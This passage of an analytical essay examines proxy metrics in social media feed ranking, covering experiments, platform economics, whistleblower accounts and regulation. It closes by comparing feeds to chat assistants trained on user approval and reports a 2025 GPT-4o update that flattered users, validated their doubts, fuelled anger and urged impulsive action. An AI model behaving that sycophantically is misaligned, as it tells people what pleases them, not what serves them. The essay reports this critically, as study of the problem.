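Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts, asking questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" As at YouTube, few users answer, so a model predicts the answers for everyone else. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

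Such a weak prediction can still improve a feed that chooses from many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer average 2.67 SD above the mean prediction. With a correlation of 0.2, their real answers would average about 0.5 SD above the mean. The calculation is the same as for regressional Goodhart, and it fails in the same way if the largest prediction errors cluster at the top of the list. Several platforms found that a single model predicted answers better for some subjects than for others, so an average correlation may hide poor predictions about politics.

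In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by predicting whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so users' answers evidently contained useful information missing from their clicks.

The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales they mostly choose 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

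A company can also choose a survey question because the answers suit its purposes. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion. The survey may still improve the feed, but it is not independent evidence of what users want.

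Buttons such as "see less like this" also let users state a preference, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Meta let people opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The few people who use negative controls still provide a useful signal. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict dislike, and adding this prediction to the ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. However, some users report or block accounts to push down their opponents' posts, so platforms have to limit how much any one person's clicks count.

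### Rating quality

A quality rating gives a post the same score for every reader. The score may come from paid raters, from a classifier trained on their ratings, or from a simple rule, such as one based on how much ordinary traffic a linked website gets. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube used a classifier to demote trashy and sensational videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking.

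Toxicity scores are quality ratings in this sense, so a platform that relies on them may demote posts that contain friendly swearing. Publishers can also learn to imitate whatever the raters rate highly.

Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, most strongly for political and health content. Operators can't easily measure this correlation from the posts their feeds show. Suppose the two were unrelated among all candidate posts, but a post needed either high predicted engagement or high quality to be shown. Nearly all the shown posts with low predicted engagement would then be high in quality, so the two would appear negatively correlated. A fair estimate requires a sample of candidates chosen independently of the ranking.

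### Demoting hostile posts

A platform can demote one kind of harmful post instead of rating quality in general. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each For You feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. If a post expressed at least four of the eight, the extension moved it down the feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led them not to remove any posts, and users who scrolled far enough still came across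 the demoted ones.

The earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), reports that such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. The extension cut exposure to them by 91%. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero. A parallel experiment makes the effect more believable, because adding hostile posts to other participants' feeds left them 2.5 degrees colder.

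Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness when surveyed in their feed. These differences were gone by the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived.

The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in engagement, but according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that users with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. The two results are compatible, because users in the earlier analysis also liked a smaller share of posts with the altered feed (4.2% against 5.0%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

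The four-out-of-eight rule is weak as a target because it counts how many kinds of hostility a post expresses rather than how serious they are. An angry rant about the other party could easily express four of the attitudes, while a calm argument for ignoring an election result might express only one or two and keep its place in the feed. If a platform adopted the rule, authors would have a reason to write the calm kind of post. A ten-day experiment in which authors didn't know about the rule can't show how many would.

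### Turning down the loudest accounts

A small number of very active, extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a platform can also limit those accounts' reach. William Brady and colleagues tried this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users received an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that ranked prolific accounts lower. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the results, which appeared in Nature in May 2026.

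The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed consistently contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-ranked feed. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more, although the three groups did not differ significantly in how they posted, liked or shared.

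The diversified feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from downranking prolific accounts. A chronological feed also exposed users to less contentious content than engagement ranking did, and it needs no classifier. Bluesky's users lean left, so users of other platforms may respond differently.

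Post counts are also a crude measure of extremity. A transport agency that posts every delay, or a reporter covering a war, may post more than any partisan, and determined partisans can split their posts across several accounts. The approach also does not address distortion caused by readers. In the experiment with a purpose-built news site, extreme readers distorted the ranking by highlighting more articles, without writing anything.

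### Approval from both sides

Bridging ranks posts by whether people who usually disagree both value them. The simplest version scores a post by the lower of two ratings, one from each side. Suppose Republicans rate one post 5 out of 5 and Democrats rate it 1, while both rate another post 3. Both posts average 3, but the second ranks higher because its lower rating is 3 rather than 1. An author can't raise a post's score by pleasing only the side that already rates it higher.

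In 2020 Facebook found that comments that attracted engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than comments popular with one side. Cunningham and colleagues report that the comments included more helpful and respectful language and that users engaged less with bullying. X's Community Notes, which adds user-written corrections to misleading posts, also favours notes that people on different sides rate as helpful.

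A new post has no ratings from either side, so a feed has to predict them or rely on the wording of the post. Both methods bring back the risk of shortcuts. Bridging can also demote accurate information. If a true report embarrasses one party, that party's supporters may rate it poorly, and it will rank below a bland post that nobody minds.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of a simulated social network with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how common emotional, moralising posts by their own side were. A bridging algorithm showed fewer of these posts, but participants then underestimated how common some of them were. The bridged feed would be more pleasant, but it could lead users to underestimate how angry other people are.

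### Letting users choose the values

Bridging and demotion both require the operator to decide what a good feed is. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of that decision to the user. It uses 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition, which are the same ones used in the study of X's feed and users' values. A language model labels which values each post expresses, the user sets how strongly to promote or demote each value, and the system combines the two to rank posts.

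The researchers tested the system on people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. Participants saw the reranked feed and X's original feed without labels and had to say which one reflected their chosen values. They could do this, but less reliably when they adjusted several values at once, since posts that suit a mixture of values may not clearly express any of them.

The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's engagement ranking, so that ranking was a very poor guide to the values people had chosen. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds. If there are no ties, that means about 53% of pairs of posts kept their relative order, compared with 50% by chance.

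However, users who recognise a feed as reflecting their chosen values may not be happy using it for a year. They may choose values they admire and then miss content they enjoy, such as football. The low use of existing controls also suggests that most people would never change the settings and would stay on the operator's default. A feed that follows users' wishes can also narrow what they see, as Milli and colleagues found with their simulated feed based on stated preferences.

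### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough field experiment on alternative rankings so far. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week make up the sample.

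The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. They chose two of these themselves, and expert judges selected the other three in a competition:

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if Perspective's newer classifiers detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved items down for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar qualities.
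- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

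The table shows differences from the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | User experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
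| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

All five rankings reduced polarization in the sample, but only two of the reductions were individually significant. User experience, an index of good and bad experiences that people recalled from the previous two weeks, became slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their beliefs contradicted, and that inserted posts may displace ones from accounts people chose to follow. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. News knowledge did not change significantly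 either, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

Because participants used these sites on a computer for only a few minutes a day, the small pooled changes in time correspond to a decline of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of about 11% on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time on the site, an outsider's change should not have increased that time. The experiment therefore suggests that some platforms could reduce hostility without losing users' time.

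However, the pooled time figures probably describe only two of the rankings. They match the separate results for the two Perspective-based rankings to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, which is unlikely to be a coincidence given how different Diverse Approval's results were. The statistical model is a likely explanation, because it compares users who joined on the same date and were equally far into the treatment on the same day. The Perspective rankings started in early September, which was also the nominal start for the control group. The other three started in October, so they would have had no matching control users in the pooled calculation. The separate results for each ranking don't have this problem, and they show that the effect on X depends on the ranking.

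### Does 0.03 SD matter?

The pooled effect on polarization corresponds to a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so it shrank by less than 4%. The result for warmth alone is significant only at the 10% level and is less certain than the result for the whole index, which includes questions about friendship.

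Stray and colleagues compare the fall in polarization with the long-term rise in America, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that the fall undoes about two and a half years of that rise. Measured in standard deviations, it undoes only about one year, because Tom Cunningham's figure of 1.1 SD over 40 years averages about 0.0275 SD a year and the fall was 0.027 SD. Either way, expressing the effect in years of polarization makes it sound larger than it is, because the rise in any single year is small.

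The researchers also describe the effect as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but those 2.1 degrees were all extra warmth towards the other party. Here about half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own. That still counts as less affective polarization because the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties is smaller. But the gap is a proxy for how well people get along, and few operators would call it a success if it shrank because people came to dislike everybody a little more.

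The effect is worth taking seriously partly because the extension worked only on computers. Most people use social media mainly on phones, so participants often saw unaltered feeds. People writing posts also had no reason to write differently, since nearly all their readers kept the normal ranking. A platform that adopted one of these rankings would reach every user and could keep it running for years. A review of other attempts to reduce polarization found a larger average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most of those attempts were one-off sessions whose effects may fade.

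The reduction in polarization is probably worth having if it does little harm to users' experience. That favours Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic over Add News, since both reduced polarization by about the same amount and only Add News clearly made people's experience worse. A change of this size is unlikely to calm a country's politics, and a platform would have to test whether the effect grows when authors respond to the new ranking.

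### Correcting one proxy with another

The two Perspective rankings use one proxy to correct another. The version that demotes toxic posts scores each item as follows:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term averages classifier scores. The bridging term covers six good qualities, the persuasion term covers manipulative qualities such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and the toxicity term uses Perspective's scores for toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats.

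Stray and colleagues had to remove several classifiers that measured the wrong thing. The nuance classifier responded mostly to comment length. Its AUC on test data was 0.88, slightly higher than the AUCs of the curiosity and reasoning classifiers, which they kept, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. They also dropped the profanity score because it too often flagged constructive posts.

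The formula kept the general toxicity score, which can mistake friendly swearing for toxicity, with a weight of one-eighth. If friendly swearing raised a post's toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.9, the post would lose 0.1 points, the same as if its compassion score had dropped by 0.6. The mistake would matter, but the other classifiers' scores could outweigh it, which is impossible when a website deletes every post above a toxicity threshold.

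The experiment also avoids the circular evaluation that weakened much research with Perspective. The researchers used Perspective to change the feeds but judged the result by asking people how they felt about each party, so a better Perspective score alone would not have counted as success. However, Jigsaw funded part of the work on these two rankings, and several of its staff are co-authors. Because of Perspective's closure, a platform would also have to test replacement classifiers before using the rankings.

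### Testing the new number on past experiments

A replacement metric is useful only if improvements in it predict improvements in the slower outcome that the operator cares about. Large platforms can check this using the A/B tests they constantly run, which randomly give users one of two versions of a product. If a company recorded both the replacement metric and the slower outcome in past tests, it can see whether the metric would have led to the right decisions.

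*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that Netflix compared predictions based on the first 14 days of 200 past tests with the results after 63 days. The predictions were consistent with the results in 95% of cases. When a prediction favoured launching a change, it was right 79% of the time. The 79% figure is more relevant to an operator because it excludes changes that nobody would have launched anyway.

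PROXIMA is a method for scoring a proxy on such a collection of tests. It combines three measurements:

reliability = 0.6 × (ρ + 1) / 2 + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

Here ρ is the correlation across experiments between the effects on the fast metric and on the slow outcome. Directional accuracy (DA) is the share of experiments in which both moved in the same direction. The fragility rate (FR) is the share of user groups in which the fast metric moved in the opposite direction to the overall slow outcome.

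Amudala tried the method on public data from an advertising trial and a short-video app. For advertising, the fast metric was website visits and the slow outcome was purchases or similar actions. For the video app, the fast metric was how many sessions users started early on, and the slow outcome was based on total watch time.

| | Advertising | Short videos |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experiments | 50 | 30 |
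| Correlation of effects (ρ) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Directional accuracy | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The video app's score is 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.62. Amudala considers directional accuracy the most important of the three and recommends the proxy despite its high fragility, because it led to the right decision in 29 of 30 experiments.

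That recommendation is too generous. The slow outcome improved in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones, so a company that ignored the data and launched everything would have done exactly as well. The experiments all simulate the same treatment on samples from a single dataset, which is why nearly all of them had the same result. Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments can't capture the variety of real ones.

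A useful test of a fast metric needs past changes that did harm as well as ones that helped. Suppose a company has run 20 experiments, of which 15 improved the slow outcome and 5 made it worse. If the fast metric rose in 14 of the improvements and 4 of the harmful changes, it correctly predicted the direction of the slow outcome in 15 of 20 experiments. That 75% accuracy is no better than assuming every change helps, and it hides the metric's failure to identify four of the five harmful changes. The company should therefore report accuracy on harmful changes separately.

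### Groups that move the other way

An average can hide a group for which the metric means the opposite. Amudala explains that more watch time may predict that a new user will stay, but in a heavy user it may signal fatigue before they quit. In the video data, users were split into five groups by activity. The overall result was nearly always positive, but the fragility rate was 68%, meaning that the fast metric moved the wrong way in three or four of the five groups in a typical experiment.

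Some of these reversals may be noise, because small groups give unreliable estimates and PROXIMA doesn't correct for testing many groups at once. But if the signs were random, only about half would be wrong. Amudala suggests that fragility below 0.70 is acceptable if directional accuracy is high. The video proxy only just meets this limit, which has no independent support.

PROXIMA also compares each group's fast metric with the slow outcome for everyone. If a change harms heavy users and the fast metric correctly falls for them, the method counts this as a failure of the proxy. To check whether the metric misleads about heavy users, an operator should compare it with the slow outcome for heavy users. For a feed, it makes sense to do the same for people in different countries, supporters of different parties, and people who often reply to posts they dislike.

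### Keeping some users on the old feed

A metric that worked well in past experiments may stop working once a platform starts to optimise it. To help detect this, the platform can keep a small random group of users, called a holdout, on the old ranking for months or years and compare them with everyone else.

An engagement test can give opposite results depending on how long it runs. Facebook gave one group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, including weaker limits on clickbait. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years the group was less active than other users. A typical launch test lasts one or two weeks, so it would probably have favoured the feed with more clickbait.

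Outcomes such as well-being and polarization are harder to track, because ranking changes usually move them by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A simple comparison needs about 17,000 survey answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, and only large platforms can collect that many. Smaller platforms would do better to ask about narrower experiences that a feed can affect more directly, such as unwanted contact from strangers.

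Like other experiments on scattered individuals, a holdout can't show how a ranking affects authors. The operator should also collect new human ratings of a random sample of recent posts every few months, and keep those ratings out of the ranking model's training data. If predicted satisfaction keeps rising while the new ratings stay flat, authors have probably learned to write posts that the model scores highly.

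## Whether the operator wants the proxy or the goal

Surveys, holdouts and tests on past experiments only help an operator that wants to know whether its feed serves its users. A sceptic could say that the large platforms don't want to know. They sell advertising, and Rafael Jiménez-Durán, an economist at Bocconi University, explains in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that this business relies on getting users to view or click on as many ads as possible. On this view, the feed does what its owner wants, so engagement isn't a poor proxy for some other aim, and only users and the public are worse off.

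Specification failures and incentive failures look alike from outside. In a specification failure, the operator wants a feed that users value but has chosen a metric that doesn't capture this. In an incentive failure, the metric captures what the operator wants, whatever the company says in public, and other people are harmed. Better measurement can fix a specification failure but not an incentive failure. It may make an incentive failure worse, because a model that predicts revenue more accurately will also be better at finding harmful posts that make money. Fixing an incentive failure requires rules or a change in what is profitable.

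Suppose a company learns that a different ranking would make its users happier but cut revenue by 2%. If it switches, it had been using the old ranking because it lacked this information, but if it keeps the old ranking anyway, another user survey won't change its decision.

### Does hostility pay?

The objection depends on hostile posts making money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this by hiding such posts from users. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension only recorded what people did for the first two weeks, then for six weeks also hid toxic text from 391 of them, who were chosen at random and not told. It counted text as toxic if it scored above 0.3 on the open classifier Detoxify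 or, for other languages, on a fallback model.

The extension hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. These were the effects per user:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Posts and comments loaded per day | −16.5 (−23%) | No clear change | No clear change |
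| Ads seen per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.5 (−6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

The count of posts and comments includes hidden ones, so it fell because people scrolled less, not because the extension removed them. Facebook places ads between posts, which probably explains why the number of ads fell about as much as the number of posts, and much more than time spent.

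At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ad views, showing 2.3 fewer ads a day cost Facebook about 1.5 cents per user per day. For 100 million similar users, the loss would be about $560 million a year if ad prices stayed the same. Toxic posts therefore seem to make money, at least on Facebook.

The experiment may still overstate what a company would lose by demoting hostility alone. With a threshold as low as 0.3, Detoxify will hide many posts that most raters would call harmless, including friendly ones with swearing, and hiding those may have caused some of the lost engagement. Results from other experiments also vary by platform. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced time spent on Facebook but increased it on X.

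Users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. If only one platform hides toxic content, it may therefore lose users' time to its competitors. It also wouldn't capture all the benefits, because people who saw less toxicity wrote less of it themselves, which benefits their readers on every platform. A rule that covered every large platform would reduce the disadvantage, though Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, warn that regulation pushes users towards less regulated sites.

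Turning personalisation off altogether can reduce use far more. In an experiment on an Indian platform, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found that users without personalised recommendations viewed 27% fewer toxic posts in a month but spent 35% less time there. Those averages imply about 12% more toxic posts per hour (0.73 / 0.65 = 1.12).

### Do users lose?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that people who use a platform less once its toxic posts are gone did not necessarily like those posts. People may be unable to resist responding to posts that make them worse off, as with angry replies on X.

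A survey experiment with 4,120 people tested for this pattern. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. Participants seemed to want more payment to read similar posts in future after a hateful post than after a neutral one, though this evidence is only suggestive. They also found the hateful post less entertaining. A post with swearing but no hate did not raise the payment they wanted, and they found it more entertaining than a milder version. A filter that treats swearing and hate alike will therefore remove some posts that users enjoy.

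A later experiment makes it harder to assume that less toxicity is better for users. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid posts with a Perspective score above 0.33 on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among the 664 participants, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD higher in those with the filter than in the others. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen non-toxic content had no such effect, so disruption of the feed can't explain the result.

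The filter also made people lonelier, and the effect was larger in feeds with many posts by ordinary acquaintances. The researchers suggest that hostile posts by people one knows show what those people are arguing about, so users who never see such posts miss part of their own social lives. Perspective also tends to flag friendly swearing, which may have added to the loneliness by hiding banter between friends, although the study doesn't establish this.

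This is one fairly small study with a surprising result. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down the feed instead of hiding them. The filter that hid posts also affected only the participants, whose friends could still see the arguments. If a platform demoted the same posts for everybody, fewer people would miss conversations that others were having. Even so, a low toxicity score is only a proxy for a feed that is good for its users.

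### What former staff told the BBC

These experiments can show that toxic posts make money, but not that companies keep them for that reason. In March 2026 the BBC published accounts by more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, some of which directly address the companies' motives.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, worked on a team trying to reduce "borderline" content, the companies' term for posts that are harmful but legal, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories. Tim said a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts when users were engaging with them, because Meta was losing ground to TikTok. He described the mood as "Where can we get like 2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter?"

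Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said Instagram launched Reels, its short-video product, in 2020 to compete with TikTok without sufficient safeguards. He gave the BBC internal research which found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than on Instagram's main feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more. Another former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 staff to growing Reels while refusing safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections.

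The figures for comments don't show that the ranking caused the abuse, since short videos may attract a different audience. Motyl's description of how Meta made decisions is more relevant. He said safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protective feature, and that those teams had an incentive to refuse because toxic posts got more engagement.

One of Motyl's documents describes a specification failure in which outrage made people engage more, and so "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". Once staff had written this down, the company could no longer claim not to know. A specification failure becomes an incentive failure when the operator learns of it and doesn't fix it because the fix would cost money.

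Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, described something closer to neglect. His team saw each post as just an ID number and relied on a separate safety team to remove harmful ones, as engineers who build a car's engine rely on others to build the brakes. As the team revised the algorithm almost weekly to gain market share, he began to see more borderline posts.

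Meta told the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", and pointed to its policies and its spending on safety. TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims fabricated and said it invests in technology that stops people from ever seeing harmful content.

Former employees can have grievances, and readers can't check an anonymous engineer's account. But Motyl supplied documents, and Tim's story resembles Facebook's earlier refusal to extend a ranking fix if it would materially reduce MSI. Meta's denial also leaves open the possibility that the company stopped limiting harmful posts and let an engagement ranking spread them, without ever deciding to amplify them.

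### When engagement hurts the company

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit harmful content. In March 2026, representatives of TikTok and Meta told the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that harmful misinformation is bad for business because advertisers don't want to appear beside it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Neither gave figures to support this.

Twitter's ad prices suggest that this pressure may not last. Many advertisers voiced concern about the site's content after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Too much else changed at the company to attribute these movements to toxicity alone, but the recovery gives other platforms little reason to fear a lasting loss.

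A stronger reason is that activity can fall in the long run, as Facebook found when it weakened its limits on clickbait for one group of users. An internal study that Motyl gave the BBC warned that Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food, but that only works for so long". Bocconi University's *Toxicity Threshold* notes that platforms moderated toxic content long before they faced steep fines, and suggests that the most profitable policy may be to remove some of it but not all.

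YouTube twice accepted lower numbers for the sake of better content. Its switch to watch time reduced views, which it no longer cared much about, and the watch time it lost by demoting trashy videos soon came back. These decisions show patience, but not a willingness to accept permanently lower use.

A company's long-term interest protects users only to the extent that unhappy users leave. It gives less protection to people who find a feed hard to stop using, and none to people who never use the platform but are affected by its influence on politics.

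The sceptic is therefore right about only some of these failures. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, so rewarding them had served neither the company nor its users. Limiting borderline posts cost Meta money, by Tim's account, and better measurement would not have changed the decision.

### Verdicts, settlements and orders

Courts and regulators can make companies pay for harm or order them to change their designs. American cases have so far mostly made companies pay, while the European Commission is trying to require design changes under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The table shows the latest reported stage of the main cases. Its American entries rely mainly on The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with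 $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

| Case | Latest reported stage | Change it seeks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| First Los Angeles trial, against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict in March 2026, which the judge declined to overturn in June | Damages only |
| Second Los Angeles trial | Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled; at the end of October the trial was due to continue against Snap alone | Damages |
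| US states against Meta | Settled in August for $17–18 billion | Child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Court ordered Meta to pay $942 million | Steps to make the platform safer |
| EU on TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary findings in February | Changes to features such as infinite scroll |
| EU on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings in July | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll |
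| EU on TikTok's For You feed | Preliminary findings in November | Rely less on engagement and more on stated preferences |

In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found that the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of it (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). If the jury was right about what they knew, the companies weren't simply measuring the wrong thing. Meta disputed that social media had caused her problems, and Google said it would appeal and that YouTube isn't a social media site. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*).

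The verdict is only indirectly relevant to hostile content. American law shields companies from liability for what users post, so jurors were instructed to ignore the content of what the plaintiff had seen, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers focused instead on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. A company could remove all three and still rank posts by how many angry replies it expects them to get.

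Legal costs of about $10 billion tied to Meta's settlement with the states helped reduce its third-quarter operating income to $13 billion, 37% less than a year earlier. Without those costs, operating income would have risen by about a tenth. But a single payment doesn't make further viewing less profitable, so it changes the company's incentives only if executives expect more such payments. They may, since thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

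Investors' reaction to a separate New Mexico privacy case suggests how large a penalty may need to be to change Meta's behavior. State officials asked for $35–40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price fell. The judge ordered $25 billion in October, and the shares then traded 2% higher, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. But Meta plans to appeal, so investors may expect it to pay less.

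The EU's first two sets of findings also concern features more than ranking. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes TikTok calling the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such changes could shorten the time people spend on a feed without reordering the posts.

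The findings of 6 November go further, and an official called them the Commission's first direct challenge to engagement-based recommendations, according to the Armenian site mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The Commission says that TikTok's feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image by recommending more of whatever they interact with. It wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit signals such as the "not interested" button. It also suggested that TikTok stop using watch time to recommend videos and test the algorithm regularly, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*.

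TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The Commission has not fined the company. TikTok can still contest the findings or offer changes, as it did to close an earlier case about advertising.

Of all these cases, the November case comes closest to regulating the objective, but banning one proxy doesn't guarantee that a better one will replace it. Without watch time, TikTok could rely more on comments and shares, and ranking by those rewards arguments. Changing the default ranking would probably do more than adding another option, because few users give explicit signals and only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that the Digital Services Act already requires. Regular tests could then show whether the new ranking is better, provided they measure how users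 are doing as well as how long they stay.

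## What carries over to specifying objectives for AI

Chat assistants are the closest parallel to feeds because AI companies train them partly on what people approve of. A thumbs-up is as easy to record as a like, and it comes right after an answer, when the user may not yet know whether the answer was good.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

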